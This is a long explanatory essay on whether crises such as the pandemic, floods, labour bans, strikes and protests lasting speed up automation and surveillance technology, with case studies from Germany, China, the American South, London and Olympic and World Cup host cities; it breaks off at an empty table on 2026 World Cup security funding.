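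This explanation is plausible, but the estimates only partly support it. If the regulation index is scaled from 0 to 1, the slowdown shrinks to between zero and one percentage point a year in the freest labour markets, but does not become an acceleration like the American one. Denmark is the only country in the sample with a labour market as flexible as that of the United States, so any conclusion about American conditions depends heavily on one small country.

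### German firms during the pandemic

These recession studies infer firms' technology adoption from data on jobs and capital. *Firm-Level Technology Adoption in Times of Crisis* (Arntz, Böhm and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a telephone survey of managers at 3,003 German establishments, conducted between October 2021 and July 2022. The sample was representative of the private and public sectors.

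The managers estimated how much of their equipment was frontier technology. Arntz and colleagues define this as technology from the late 2000s onwards that is fully integrated into a firm's central IT system and works largely without human intervention. Examples are cloud computing and chatbots in the office, and smart robots and predictive maintenance in the factory. About 26% of the frontier investments in office equipment and 11% of those in production equipment involved AI.

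The frontier share of office equipment rose by 3.0 percentage points between 2016 and 2021, to 8.7%, compared with a rise of 2.0 points in the previous five years. Most of the later period and most of its investment came before the pandemic, so the faster rise does not show that the pandemic sped up adoption. About 26% of firms made a frontier investment in office equipment before March 2020, while 10.1% made one because of the pandemic. Only 3.7% of firms named a pandemic investment as their most important one of the period.

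Adoption did not accelerate in factories. The share of production equipment that was frontier technology rose by 0.7 percentage points, half the increase of the previous five years, and almost no firm reported buying production technology because of the pandemic.

Arntz and colleagues then estimated in two ways what would have happened to office equipment without COVID-19. One estimate relies on the reasons that managers gave. Firms that invested because of the pandemic raised their frontier share by about 5 points more than similar firms that did not. Since these firms made up 10.1% of the total, the average effect across all firms was

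5.0 × 0.101 ≈ 0.5 percentage points.

The true effect is probably smaller. The firms that invested because of the pandemic had already reported more ambitious plans in 2016, so some of their 5 points would have come anyway. The calculation also leaves out firms that cancelled projects because of the pandemic, since the survey did not cover cancellations. Even the upper bound is only a sixth of the 3.0-point increase.

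The other estimate includes the cancelled projects by extending the pre-pandemic pace of investment. Arntz and colleagues did this once with the investments firms had made before March 2020 and once with the plans a smaller group of firms had reported in 2016.

| Increase in the frontier share of office equipment, in percentage points | Before the pandemic (3.54 years) | During the pandemic (2.11 years) |
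| --- | --- | --- |
| From the investments firms made | 3.20 | 0.64 |
| If the pre-pandemic pace had continued | 3.20 | 1.91 |
| If firms had followed their 2016 plans | 3.53 | 2.11 |

The actual investments add up to more than 3.0 points because the frontier share fell by 0.84 points at firms that made no investments. During the pandemic, investment was about 1.3 points below the earlier pace. Firms had been adding 0.9 points a year, so the shortfall equals about 1.4 years of normal investment. Measured against the 2016 plans, the shortfall is about 1.5 points.

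Projecting an earlier trend forward can overstate what would have happened, as it did for online shopping in some sectors. The plans are a partial check on this. If the planned increase is spread evenly over the period, 3.53 points of it would have come before the pandemic. Firms achieved 3.20, so they were roughly on schedule until 2020. They fell far behind only after that.

Pandemic investments had a small average effect on the frontier share because most of them were secondary. When a firm's main investment was a response to the pandemic, it raised the share about as much as a main investment made before the pandemic. Lack of time to extend the purchases to the rest of a firm's equipment therefore does not seem to explain the small average.

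The evidence is probably weakest on what caused the slowdown. Arntz and colleagues measured how hard the pandemic had hit each firm, including weeks of forced closure, lost revenue, supply problems and local hospital admissions, and found that none of these reliably predicted changes in investment. This counts against the idea that lockdowns simply prevented firms from installing equipment. It fits a general rise in uncertainty that affected every firm, but it also means that comparing hard-hit and lightly hit firms does not confirm that the pandemic was responsible.

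The interviews ended in mid-2022, so they could not show whether firms later made up the lost investment. Firms that had invested during the pandemic generally had no more ambitious plans for 2021 to 2026 than other firms. The exceptions were the 3.7% whose main investment was a response to the pandemic, too few to change the national trend. Arntz and colleagues suggest that the energy-price shock that followed the pandemic may have held German investment down for longer.

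### A push or a shift

Arntz and colleagues contrast a crisis shift with a "crisis push", in which firms adopt new technology faster overall than they would have without the crisis. A crisis could cause both at once, but the German results support only the shift.

More than half of the frontier office investments that firms made because of the pandemic were for remote work, either IT infrastructure or tools for communication and collaboration. Before the pandemic, such purchases made up just over a tenth. The share for management, product design and planning technology fell from about 12% of investments before the pandemic to about 1% of those made because of it. Cloud computing had a similar share in both groups.

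At firms that invested because of the pandemic, the share of employees working from home rose by about 21 percentage points more than at otherwise similar firms. These firms also relied less on short-time work, a German scheme in which the state replaces part of the pay of employees whose hours are cut. The share of staff on the scheme rose by 11 points on average, but by 5 to 7 points less at these firms. Better-run firms may have been more likely both to invest and to keep their staff busy, so the investments may not explain all of the difference.

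Another German survey produced the opposite main result. *The Pandemic Push* (Gathmann, Kagerl and colleagues, 2023) surveyed about 2,000 private establishments in February 2021. Almost two thirds had invested in digital technology during the first year of the pandemic, and about half had done so because of it. Hardware such as laptops and cameras was the most common purchase, at 59% of establishments, followed by communication software at 40% and remote access at 36%.

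The two surveys measured different things. Gathmann and colleagues count a firm as a pandemic investor if it bought ten laptops in April 2020 for staff to work from home. Arntz and colleagues classify personal computers as an older digital technology, so the same purchase does not increase their frontier share. Gathmann and colleagues also counted how many firms bought something, whereas Arntz and colleagues estimated how much of a firm's equipment changed. The February 2021 survey did not cover robots or other production technology, but almost no firm in the later survey had bought these because of the pandemic.

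Even for everyday digital tools, purchases prompted by the pandemic do not always mean faster adoption. A firm may have bought laptops in 2020 because of lockdowns and then skipped the replacement it had planned for 2021. In the survey by Gathmann and colleagues, half of firms invested because of the pandemic, but only 29% thought that it had accelerated or expanded their digital investment. Large establishments were much more likely to think so, with 80% of those with at least 200 employees reporting this effect, compared with 24% of those with fewer than ten.

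Only 2% of firms told Gathmann and colleagues that the pandemic had slowed their adoption of digital technology, a figure that is harder to reconcile with the results of Arntz and colleagues. If frontier investment fell as far as the extrapolation implies, more managers should have noticed. They may have been thinking of laptops and video calls when they answered, or may not have counted a postponed project as a slowdown. The survey also took place early in the pandemic, when a project that ended up delayed could still have seemed likely to go ahead on time.

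The evidence from Norway resembles the German push result. Arntz and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Barth, Bryson and Dale-Olsen that Norwegian firms had adopted new technology because of the pandemic. Such a finding shows that the crisis prompted some adoption, but to show that it raised the overall pace, researchers would also have to subtract the projects that firms dropped.

### Chinese factories without migrant workers

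German firms that lacked work during the pandemic could put their staff on short-time work. Many Chinese factories were instead short of workers. About 290 million people from rural China, nearly 40% of the country's workforce, work away from their home townships. Between 2020 and 2022, lockdowns and travel rules repeatedly kept many of them from reaching the cities.

In *COVID-19, Migrants, and Automation in China*, an undated working paper, Jiang and Li tested whether the shortage changed what firms invented. They ranked 2,200 counties by the migrant share of their 2015 population and counted patent applications from 2015 to 2024 that concerned robots, robotic arms or automated vehicles. After the pandemic began, a county with a migrant share one standard deviation higher filed about 4% more robot patents than it otherwise would have. Total patenting did not change, so inventors seem to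 have moved towards automation without inventing more overall.

The increase was small in 2021, grew in 2022 and remained large to the end of the data, after the restrictions had ended. Jiang and Li argue that this timing rules out a simpler explanation, that engineers idled by the shutdowns wrote up old ideas. If they had, patents should have peaked in 2020 and declined as factories reopened.

The pattern across counties also fits a shortage of workers. The increase in robot patenting appeared only where a large share of the local population already had jobs, so firms could not easily replace the missing migrants with local people. An early survey found that firms in migrant-dependent regions had more absent workers and were more likely to have raised wages, but had no more trouble with supplies or logistics than firms elsewhere.

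However, the size of the shortage is uncertain. Jiang and Li describe a fall of nearly 60% in migrant labour, based on a household survey in which the share of people working away from their hometown dropped from 26.7% in 2018 to 12.2% in 2020. They also cite the official count of migrant workers, which fell by 5.17 million, or less than 2%, in 2020. The survey may have included interruptions that the official count missed, but the wide gap between the two figures makes it hard to judge how severe a shortage has to be before firms respond.

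Patents also measure invention rather than use, and a firm can patent a robot that no factory ever installs. Jiang and Li note that robot installations in China nearly doubled between 2019 and 2022 while they stagnated in the rest of the world. This is a before-and-after comparison, however, and rising wages and an ageing population had already been encouraging Chinese firms to buy robots for years. The patent evidence supports a lasting change in the direction of invention, but it does not show how many of the new robots China would have installed anyway.

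The German and Chinese results suggest that whether a crisis leads firms to automate depends more on what it makes scarce than on how severe it is. Jiang and Li argue that lockdowns cut off Chinese firms' labour but left demand for their products relatively intact, so machines that replaced missing workers were immediately useful. German manufacturers with idle staff and uncertain orders had little reason to buy such machines.

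### What happened to the early forecasts

In a 2020 paper published through the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, Lei Ding and Julieth Saenz Molina asked whether COVID-19 was causing "forced automation". They used the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of American households that records who has a job and in which occupation, but not what equipment employers have installed. Such data can show that jobs open to automation are disappearing, but not that automation is the cause, since a closed restaurant loses its cashiers whether or not it buys an ordering kiosk. The question was still open two years later, when Bonilla-Mejía, Flórez and colleagues (2022) studied it for Colombia in *Is the Covid-19 pandemic fast-tracking automation in developing countries?*

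McKinsey consultants were more confident, claiming in the title of their 2020 report that COVID-19 had pushed companies over a "technology tipping point" and "transformed business forever". This was wrong for advanced equipment in Germany, at least until 2022. Automation forced by the pandemic should have been easiest to find in factories, where machines can most readily replace people who have to work close together, but almost no German manufacturer reported any. The Chinese patents are better evidence for the forecast, though there the effect appeared only in places that had run out of workers.

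In 2021 Barrero, Bloom and Davis made a narrower forecast that proved much more accurate. They argued that working from home would last because so many firms and employees had tried it, and in the United States it has stayed far above its pre-pandemic trend. Bloom and colleagues had seen the same thing on a small scale before the pandemic, when a Chinese company experimented with working from home and then kept it.

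Sunk costs can't explain much of why remote work lasted, since the investments in equipment were, according to Arntz and colleagues, relatively minor and reversible at short notice. What firms and employees learned from the forced trial explains it better. The crisis may also have improved the tools, since Bloom, Davis and Zhestkova found in 2021 that American patent applications had shifted towards technologies that support working from home.

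## Natural experiments with floods, labour bans, strikes and protests

When a sudden outside shock hits some places but not similar ones, researchers can use the unaffected places to estimate what would have happened without it. A before-and-after comparison of the affected places alone can't show this.

### The Mississippi flood of 1927

The Chinese patent data suggest that a shortage of workers leads inventors to focus on machines, but they don't show whether anyone used the machines for long. Evidence of lasting use comes from the Mississippi flood of 1927, when the river broke through its levees in 145 places and flooded 26,000 square miles of the American South. Cotton planters there depended on low-paid Black labourers and on sharecroppers, tenants who paid their rent with part of the crop. Many of these families spent months in Red Cross camps that white planters effectively controlled,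 where guards beat people who tried to leave. Many later moved away for good, despite the planters' efforts to keep them.

Hornbeck and Naidu (2013), in *When the Levee Breaks*, followed 163 counties in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Tennessee from 1900 to 1970. They compared flooded counties with unflooded ones in the same state that had looked similar before the 1927 flood. Between 1920 and 1930, the Black share of the population fell by 14% in flooded counties relative to unflooded ones, and it was still lower in 1970. White newcomers roughly offset the loss of Black residents and probably cost landowners more, but no county wage records exist to confirm this.

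Farms in the flooded counties mechanised slowly. By 1930, the relative value of their equipment had only returned to its pre-flood level, but by 1940 it was well above that level. Hornbeck and Naidu's estimates imply that the flood added 0.01 tractors per farm by 1930, 0.04 by 1940, 0.17 by 1954 and 0.62 by 1970.

This timing counts against the simpler explanation that farmers replaced wrecked equipment with newer models. If that were the cause, the flooded counties would have moved ahead immediately, and the others would have caught up as their own equipment wore out. Being near a big river doesn't explain the pattern either. Hornbeck and Naidu ran the same comparison along other major Southern rivers, which had no such flood, and found little sign that Black residents left or that farms mechanised faster.

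The planters mechanised because the cheap labour had gone, and they would have preferred to keep it. Mechanisation doesn't seem to have been a more profitable option that they had overlooked before the flood. If it had been, the price of farmland should have risen soon after the flood, and it did not.

The unflooded counties still hadn't caught up by 1970, even though the whole region mechanised after 1940 and any tractor bought in the 1930s had long since worn out. This looks more like a ratchet effect than a pull-forward, because the unflooded counties should eventually have caught up if the flood had only made farms buy tractors sooner. Other differences between the counties could have developed over four decades, as Hornbeck and Naidu acknowledge, so the results up to 1940 are more reliable than the later ones.

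### The end of the bracero programme

Under the bracero programme, Mexican labourers did seasonal work on American farms. The US government ended the programme in late 1964, hoping to raise American farm workers' wages. This shut out almost half a million Mexican workers. In *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2018) compared states by how heavily they had relied on braceros.

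Clemens and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of the ban on wages or employment. If farmers had kept the same crops and methods, wages should have risen most in the states that lost the most workers, but the researchers could rule out a wage effect as large as that theory predicts. They attribute this largely to farmers adopting less labour-intensive technology or changing what they grew.

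Growers could adapt to the shortage by giving up vegetables that need hand-picking, without buying machines, so the absence of a wage rise does not show how much technology they adopted.

Neither farm case shows what happens when a labour shortage ends. The flood lasted months, but the workers stayed away after it ended, and the bracero ban was meant to be permanent. If cheap labour had returned after two years, some planters might have sold their tractors.

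### The London Underground strike of 2014

A 48-hour strike by London Underground staff in February 2014 closed 171 of the network's 270 stations for at least part of that time. *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation* (Larcom, Rauch and Willems, 2015) used travel-card records to follow 18,113 regular commuters from 19 January to 15 February. It compared those whose morning journey changed during the strike with those who kept to their usual one.

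Larcom and colleagues counted lasting switches among commuters who had made exactly the same journey every working day before the strike. On 14 February, eight days after the strike ended, the share travelling between different stations than before it was 5.4 percentage points higher among those whose journey had changed during the strike than among the rest. The claim that one commuter in 20 kept a new route is based on this difference.

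That figure may be somewhat high. Someone about to start a new job might have changed route during and after the strike anyway. Classifying commuters by whether their usual station had closed, which they couldn't control, gives 2.6 points. But this method misses people who had to change route because a station where they switched trains had closed, so it probably understates the effect. A range of one in 40 to one in 20 seems fair.

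The switchers appear to have learned something, since the strike generally had a larger effect on commuters in areas where the Tube map distorts distances most. Commuters on slow lines were also more likely to switch routes. Across everyone whose route the strike had disrupted, including those who went back to their old one, the average saving was about 20 seconds on a 32-minute journey.

Larcom and colleagues calculate that the time saved outweighed the time lost during the strike, but they assume the savings lasted four years. They observed only six working days after the strike, when some commuters were still alternating between routes.

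Forced learning is also the best explanation for why remote work lasted, but the strike suggests that it rarely changes habits for good when the alternative is only slightly better. At least 19 in 20 of the disrupted commuters made no lasting change attributable to the strike, even though keeping the new route would have taken no extra money or effort.

### Protests and police purchases in China

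The most direct evidence on AI comes from Chinese police departments. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) asked whether local unrest leads police to buy facial recognition, whether the purchases reduce later unrest, and whether the contracts make the suppliers more innovative.

Beraja and colleagues measured unrest with GDELT, a database that extracts events from news reports, and found 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. They searched almost three million government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019 and identified 28,023 that public-security agencies had signed with facial-recognition firms. In one, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people. They compared prefectures, the administrative level below the province, quarter by quarter.

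An increase in a prefecture's unrest of one standard deviation, or about 18 events, led to a rise in police purchases of 0.2 standard deviations, or roughly 0.7 contracts, in the next quarter. That response was strong compared with the average of 1.7 contracts a quarter, but such a large increase in unrest was unusual, since the average prefecture had only 2.4 events a quarter.

#### How the weather isolates the effect of unrest

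Unrest and police purchases might have a common cause. For example, a fast-growing city could have both more land disputes and more money for software. Beraja and colleagues adjusted for local income, population and government revenue, but they couldn't measure every possible common cause, so they also looked for unrest that happened partly by chance.

Suppose people in two similar cities are equally angry in the same week, but a thunderstorm keeps the residents of one at home, so only the other has a protest. If the police in the city with the protest then buy facial recognition and the police in the stormy city don't, differences in wealth or policing can't be the reason.

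To apply this idea to the whole country, Beraja and colleagues used 18 daily weather measures, such as rain, wind, thunder and visibility, and combinations of them. They also recorded whether unrest had occurred elsewhere in China that day, because a storm can't stop a protest that nobody had planned. They then used LASSO, a statistical procedure for selecting predictors, to find the combinations that best predicted local unrest. The strongest predictor was thunder on a day with unrest elsewhere. They added up the predicted unrest for each quarter and tested whether police purchases followed it.

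They did, and the estimated effect was 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations, larger than the 0.2 from the simple comparison. The larger figure depends partly on luck, because the procedure splits the data at random. When Beraja and colleagues repeated it with 100 different random seeds, the median estimate was 0.24, so 0.2 to 0.25 is the safer estimate.

The method also assumes that the weather affects purchases only through unrest. A destructive storm might lead a city to buy monitoring systems even if nobody protested. Beraja and colleagues tested the assumption by using the weather alone as a predictor, without unrest elsewhere. It hardly predicted local unrest and did not predict purchases at all, as one would expect if the assumption holds.

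#### Did the technology stay?

Purchases jumped in the quarter after the unrest, and the effect then faded. The police still had what they had bought, so they had more facial recognition technology than before. But purchases by police and other government bodies were rising steadily across China from 2013, and a prefecture without unrest may have bought the same system a year or two later. Beraja and colleagues tracked purchases for three quarters after the unrest and did not examine whether departments renewed their contracts or kept the systems running. Their results are therefore compatible with either a ratchet effect, in which the increase lasts, or a pull-forward of purchases that would have happened anyway.

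Other changes in police departments suggest that the systems would be hard to remove. After unrest, departments bought more high-resolution cameras, which supply the software's images. A year after buying AI, they were hiring fewer officers, and more of the recruits had desk jobs instead of patrol work. A department that has let its patrols shrink would have to rebuild them if it gave up the software.

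#### The effect on later protest

Police buy facial recognition where they expect trouble, so simply comparing unrest in places with and without it would be misleading. Beraja and colleagues instead measured how much unrest rose in each prefecture when the weather favoured it. In a prefecture whose police had accumulated one standard deviation more AI, such weather raised unrest by about a quarter less. Where the police had accumulated both AI and cameras, the reduction was at least half. Cameras without AI made no detectable difference.

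Facial recognition that hospitals, schools and public banks bought didn't have this effect either. This makes it less likely that well-run, technologically advanced prefectures simply have fewer protests. The police who bought the most AI may still have cracked down harder in other ways. Beraja and colleagues tested two such explanations, past police hiring and local leaders' hopes of promotion, and neither accounted for the result.

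The evidence that AI suppresses unrest is weaker than the evidence that unrest leads to purchases. In the basic estimate, the interaction between AI and weather is significant only at the 10% level, although it passes the 5% level after adjusting for population. The unrest data also come from news reports, so if the same departments became better at keeping protests out of the news, the measured decline would overstate the real one. Beraja and colleagues reply that they found similar results for protests, demands and threats, which differ in how sensitive they are, and that the authorities have generally not censored news of local unrest.

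#### What the suppliers gained

To measure innovation, Beraja and colleagues counted the new software products and major upgrades that Chinese firms must register with the government. They followed firms that won their first government contract from a public-security agency in a prefecture where unrest had been above the median in the previous quarter. Two years later, these firms had produced about 10 more products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. About five of these were commercial products, such as a recognition system for shops. Before the contract, their output had followed the same path as other firms'.

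They were also 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting than firms whose first contract came from another kind of agency in a place with as much unrest. This estimate rests on few cases, since there were only 176 export deals among 7,837 firms.

Police contracts bring a supplier revenue and can also give it access to large amounts of government data on which to train its software. The firm can then reuse what it learns from police footage in a product for shopkeepers. This resembles the theory that shortages redirect invention, except that here demand from the state redirects it.

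Police contracts signed after quiet quarters also raised suppliers' commercial software output, by a similar or slightly smaller amount, so the gain does not depend on a crisis. Unrest contributed by leading the police to sign more contracts.

Beraja and colleagues found no sign that facial-recognition firms without contracts were worse off, but they could not tell whether the extra work drew engineers and money away from other kinds of AI. If it did, part of the boom was a shift of resources within AI caused by the crisis, rather than overall growth.

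Beraja and colleagues conclude that AI and autocracy can reinforce each other, since unrest leads to purchases of facial recognition, these purchases lead to better technology, and better technology leads to firmer control. Evidence supports each step, but no one has observed the cycle repeat several times. If facial recognition reduces protest, it also removes one of the reasons to buy more, which would slow the cycle. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI, or that its AI industry depends mainly on repression.

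### Lost labour, forced learning and state demand

The three mechanisms leave technology in place for different reasons, so different changes would reverse its adoption. Planters kept buying tractors because the workers never came back, and a return of cheap labour would have weakened their reason to do so. Commuters kept a route because they had learned that it was better, and they still knew this after the strike ended. The Chinese police kept buying because they wanted control and had the budget for it. The purchases could end if the government's aims changed, but the suppliers would still have their improved software and could sell it elsewhere.

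The people affected also had different amounts of choice. A commuter who disliked the new route could go back to the old one the next morning. Residents of a Chinese city can't opt out of police cameras, so the cameras' continued use isn't evidence that they serve residents well. The planters fall in between, because they chose the tractors but only after losing the option they preferred.

Machinery for planting and cultivating was already available before the flood, but Southern planters had left it largely unused because labour was so cheap. A labour shortage leads to much less new automation where no machine can yet do the work, or where employers already automate whatever they can. The South's low wages also depended on racial violence and on laws that restricted Black workers' movement, so the size of the effect is a poor guide to modern labour markets.

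The Tube result comes from individuals making a free choice they could instantly reverse, so it may not hold for an organisation that has to retrain staff or sign a contract.

In China, a police department could order facial recognition within months of a protest, whereas French police could not lawfully use even less intrusive camera software until parliament had passed an act. Courts, elections and data-protection rules could make protests less likely to lead to purchases, and a ban on reusing police data would remove one of the suppliers' main advantages. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, a 2023 follow-up by the same four economists, found the effect outside China too. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import Chinese facial recognition, especially in years of domestic unrest.

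Facial recognition also suits this cycle unusually well, because it is useful for controlling crowds and improves with the images that governments hold. Unrest may do less to spread technologies that lack these two properties. The procurement records end in 2019, before China's COVID-19 health codes existed and language models were widely used, so they can't show whether either spread the same way.

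## Olympic Games and World Cups: what host cities kept

The host of an Olympic Games or a football World Cup buys security systems to meet a fixed deadline, before anything has happened, whereas Chinese police bought facial recognition after unrest. The host also promises the organisers that the event will be safe, which makes security spending hard to refuse. For the 2026 World Cup, Mackin reports in *Vancouver’s World Cup organizers have big plans for surveillance camera network* that the city sought bids for up to 200 new cameras to meet the security requirements of FIFA, football's governing body.

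Much of the security that hosts buy is standard. After Palestinian gunmen attacked the Israeli team at the 1972 Munich Games, Montreal spent $100 million on security in 1976 and installed what was probably the first large camera system at an Olympics. In *Olympic Rings of Steel*, a chapter written before the 2012 London Games, Fussey and Coaffee argue that the International Olympic Committee has since carried a similar package from host to host, whatever the local threat. Costs tend to rise from one host to the next. Interviewed by McGillivray (2012) in *Mega-events like the Olympics leave behind much more than fond memories*, the political scientist Colin Bennett explains that after a quiet Games "we know that nothing bad happened, but not why", so the next host copies everything and adds more.

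Security companies told Fussey and Coaffee that the prospect of public-sector business afterwards perhaps attracted them more than the Games themselves. London's tenders asked bidders to supply a "security legacy" for the Olympic Park. Foreign governments can also see the Games as an opportunity. Rodriguez and Bowe (2012), in *London 2012*, quote a leaked cable from the US embassy in Brazil, written soon after Rio de Janeiro won the 2016 Games: "Taking advantage of the Games to work security issues should be a priority."

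All this explains why hosts buy so much. Whether they keep it depends on what they bought, who owns it and what else they can use it for.

### Beijing 2008 and 2022

After it was chosen in 2001 to host the 2008 Olympics, Beijing built a city-wide camera network called the Grand Beijing Safeguard Sphere. A trade magazine put its cost at over $6 billion, but the network covered much more than Olympic venues, so the figure is not the cost of securing the Games. Some tickets, including those for the opening ceremony, contained radio tags that let the organisers track their holders' movements.

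The number of cameras in Beijing is uncertain. Fussey and Coaffee cite estimates of more than 300,000 public cameras, while Rodriguez and Bowe write that the authorities installed 200,000. Both could be right if the city already had 100,000, but neither gives a figure for the years before the Games. They may also define the cameras differently, since the network covered both private and public spaces.

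Beijing kept its surveillance network after the 2008 Games. *In the Shadow of the Spectacle* (Molnar 2013), a doctoral thesis on the legacy of the Vancouver Games, mentions reports that the network was used for routine surveillance of Chinese citizens. In 2015 Beijing's police announced that cameras covered every part of the capital.

It is much less clear that the Games caused this. China was also running a "Safe Cities" programme to put cameras in some 600 cities. Fussey and Coaffee think the Olympics, the 2010 Shanghai Expo and the 2010 Asian Games in Guangzhou helped drive it, but nearly all of the 600 cities hosted no such event. Beijing would probably have built a large network anyway, though perhaps later.

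Beijing already had a camera network when it hosted the Winter Games in February 2022, so the main addition was health controls. Athletes, officials and journalists lived in a "closed loop" of hotels, venues and transport, and reported their health every day through an app called My2022. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found a flaw in the app's encryption that could have exposed those reports. The closed loop ended with the Games, and China dropped most of its COVID-19 controls that December, which removed the reason for daily health reports. Beijing stopped using the health system but kept the camera network, which was useful for everyday policing.

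### London 2012

London already had most of the technology. It had put cameras and number-plate readers around its financial district after the IRA bombings of the early 1990s, and later used similar readers to charge drivers entering the city centre. Newham, the borough where much of the Olympic Park now stands, introduced facial recognition on its street cameras in 1998. In 2003 Mile End Underground station, a few kilometres away, tested software that flagged abandoned luggage by comparing live pictures with an image of an empty platform. France legalised software for the same purpose 20 years later, ahead of the Paris Games.

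In 2007, the police opened a large control room in Lambeth that could receive camera footage from London's 32 boroughs. They planned to track suspects during the Games with the city's growing network of number-plate readers. At the Olympic Park, construction workers had to pass biometric hand scanners, and an electric fence replaced the original wooden one. Fussey and Coaffee give a security budget of £600 million, while Rodriguez and Bowe put the cost at nearly £1 billion by July 2012.

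Both works predicted that much of this would stay, but they were published before the opening ceremony, so they can't show what did. The control room was likely to last because the police had also built it for the Notting Hill Carnival, the London Marathon and other regular events. The army quickly removed some of the most conspicuous equipment, the anti-aircraft missiles it had placed on the roofs of blocks of flats.

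#### Does live facial recognition come from the Games?

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people walking past with a watchlist. London's Metropolitan Police began using it operationally in early 2020, and one of the first deployments was in Stratford, beside the Olympic Park. Newham had used facial recognition in the same borough in 1998, but these two examples alone do not show that its use continued through the Games.

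The steps are only weakly connected. Newham's system used software from a different company and came 14 years before the Games. The Metropolitan Police began its live trials at the 2016 Notting Hill Carnival, four years after the Games. In the meantime, advances in machine learning had made face matching far more accurate, and the police had built up large, searchable collections of custody photographs.

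Cardiff hosted only some football matches during the 2012 Olympics and had no Olympic Park to secure, yet South Wales Police introduced live facial recognition at about the same time as London. They first used it at the 2017 Champions League football final, and the Home Office helped to pay for the technology. Better software and national funding explain its adoption in both cities, while the Olympics could explain it only in London.

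The Games may still have made a small contribution. After the London riots of August 2011, the Associated Press reported that Scotland Yard was running photographs of suspects through face-matching software that it was considering for the Olympics. This gave the police some experience, but searching still photographs after a crime differs from scanning a crowd. The Carnival and the Cardiff final suggest that ordinary large events held every year did more than the Olympics to bring live facial recognition into use.

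### Tokyo 2020

Before the Games, railway companies, shops and neighbourhood associations ran many of the cameras in Tokyo's public places. The organisers added facial recognition at the entrances for accredited athletes, officials, staff and journalists. The Japanese company NEC supplied the system and planned it for about 300,000 people. It checked whether each pass belonged to the person holding it, which is much less intrusive than searching a crowd. Once the venues closed, there was nobody left to check.

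Because of the pandemic, which delayed the Games until 2021, Japan's government added a health app for visitors, for which it first agreed to pay about 7.3 billion yen ($67 million). After the organisers barred spectators from abroad, the government cut the contract to about 3.8 billion yen and dropped a planned facial-recognition function before the app launched. Japan later processed ordinary arrivals through other online services and ended its COVID-19 border checks in 2023.

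A more lasting system appeared outside the venues. In July 2021 the railway company JR East started using facial recognition at stations as part of its security for the Games. Its watchlist was to include wanted suspects, people behaving suspiciously, and people released from prison or on parole after serious crimes against the company or its passengers. In September, about two weeks after the Paralympics ended, the *Yomiuri Shimbun* newspaper reported on the last group. Critics objected that people who had served their sentences should be able to take a train without being watched. JR East removed that group the same day but kept the rest of the system.

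JR East's reversal was only partial. Criticism led it to change who could be on the watchlist, but the cameras and software stayed in place. The system did not depend on the Games, since suspects also use stations in ordinary years.

The later increase in cameras on Japanese trains has a separate cause. In October 2021 a man stabbed a passenger and started a fire on a Tokyo train, and the government then required cameras in new carriages on many lines. Someone comparing Japanese trains in 2019 and 2024 could easily mistake the effects of that attack for effects of the Olympics.

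### Athens, Vancouver and Rio de Janeiro

#### Athens 2004

Greece had little security infrastructure when it prepared for the first Summer Games after September 2001. It spent about $1.5 billion on security, five times what Sydney spent in 2000. A third of the Greek total went on electronic surveillance. The American contractor SAIC was to combine 29 subsystems into one command system. The subsystems included more than 1,000 cameras, a surveillance airship and software that transcribed recorded speech.

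The command system was not working in time for the Games. Molnar writes that the authorities fell back on traditional policing and 70,000 soldiers. But many of the cameras worked and stayed up afterwards, officially to monitor traffic.

The police then used the cameras to watch political demonstrations, a clear case of function creep. According to Rodriguez and Bowe, the head of the Greek data-protection authority said that police use of the cameras "directly breached" privacy rules, and resigned together with his deputies. In 2007 Greece changed its data-protection law to exempt surveillance cameras.

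Athens also shows that a system's price is a poor guide to how long it will last. Integrating the subsystems was the expensive part, and it did not benefit the Games. A single camera on a pole needs no such integration, costs little to run and is useful to any police force.

#### Vancouver 2010

Canada's federal police rented 900 cameras from Honeywell and put them around the venues of the Vancouver Winter Games. The contract included removal, and all of the cameras were removed afterwards. For this reason, people sometimes describe Vancouver as a host city where institutions lasted longer than the equipment.

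Molnar found that after the 2010 Winter Olympics, Vancouver kept a network of 84 cameras of its own and another 10 that staff could move from place to place. The provincial and federal governments had paid about 2.5 million Canadian dollars for the expansion, including a monitoring station. Before the Games, the city's emergency office had promised to remove all the cameras immediately afterwards unless the council decided otherwise. Some stayed on their buildings, switched off, and were used again for fireworks displays and the 2011 ice hockey finals.

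The rules changed along with the equipment. The emergency office said that provincial privacy law didn't apply to its movable cameras because they provided "situational awareness", such as finding a clear route for an ambulance. A privacy assessment promised that the office would not record or store images, but senior officials never signed it, and the office used the cameras to record during the Games. Two researchers who later studied the control room found that operators mostly kept to the policy but sometimes followed people they took for gang members.

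Vancouver is one of the most useful cases because earlier camera proposals there had failed. In 1996 the police proposed 16 cameras for a poor district in the east of the city centre, but public opposition defeated the plan. In 2006 they proposed cameras for a nightlife district, partly with the Games in mind, but that plan was not carried out either. The city got a permanent public network only after Olympic funding arrived.

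#### Rio de Janeiro 2016

Rio's Olympic security reused systems from earlier events. The command centres that brought police, army and emergency services together dated from the 2014 World Cup. The city's operations centre had opened in 2010 after deadly floods. For the Games, Brazil added about 2,000 cameras to at least 2,500 already in the city, and spent about $8 million on four balloons carrying military-grade cameras. Each balloon could stay up for 72 hours, and the four together could cover about 13% of the city.

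*Brazil's Olympic surveillance legacy* (2016), published just after the Games by the digital-rights group Access Now, predicted that the equipment would be around for a long time. It cited justice ministry statements that the police would use the balloons for daily security. Those statements show what officials intended in 2016, but they are weak evidence that the police kept paying to fly the balloons. The evidence that the command centres would last is stronger, because they had already outlasted one event and had other uses.

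Germany's 2006 World Cup left much less behind. It relied largely on mobile cameras, and Fussey and Coaffee report that its security legacy consisted of professional networks rather than physical equipment. Together with Vancouver's 900 rented cameras, this suggests that how a host acquires a system strongly affects whether the system stays, because a city has to decide to take down cameras it owns, while a rental contract makes removal the default.

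### The World Cup of 2026

The United States, Canada and Mexico hosted the men's World Cup from 11 June to 19 July 2026. US officials often put federal security funding at more than $1 billion. The White House's *Federal Success Stories & Metrics* (2026) gives a total of $1.2 billion, which includes money for public transport and for places that hosted no matches.

| Federal money | Amount | Recipients |
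| --- | --- | --- |
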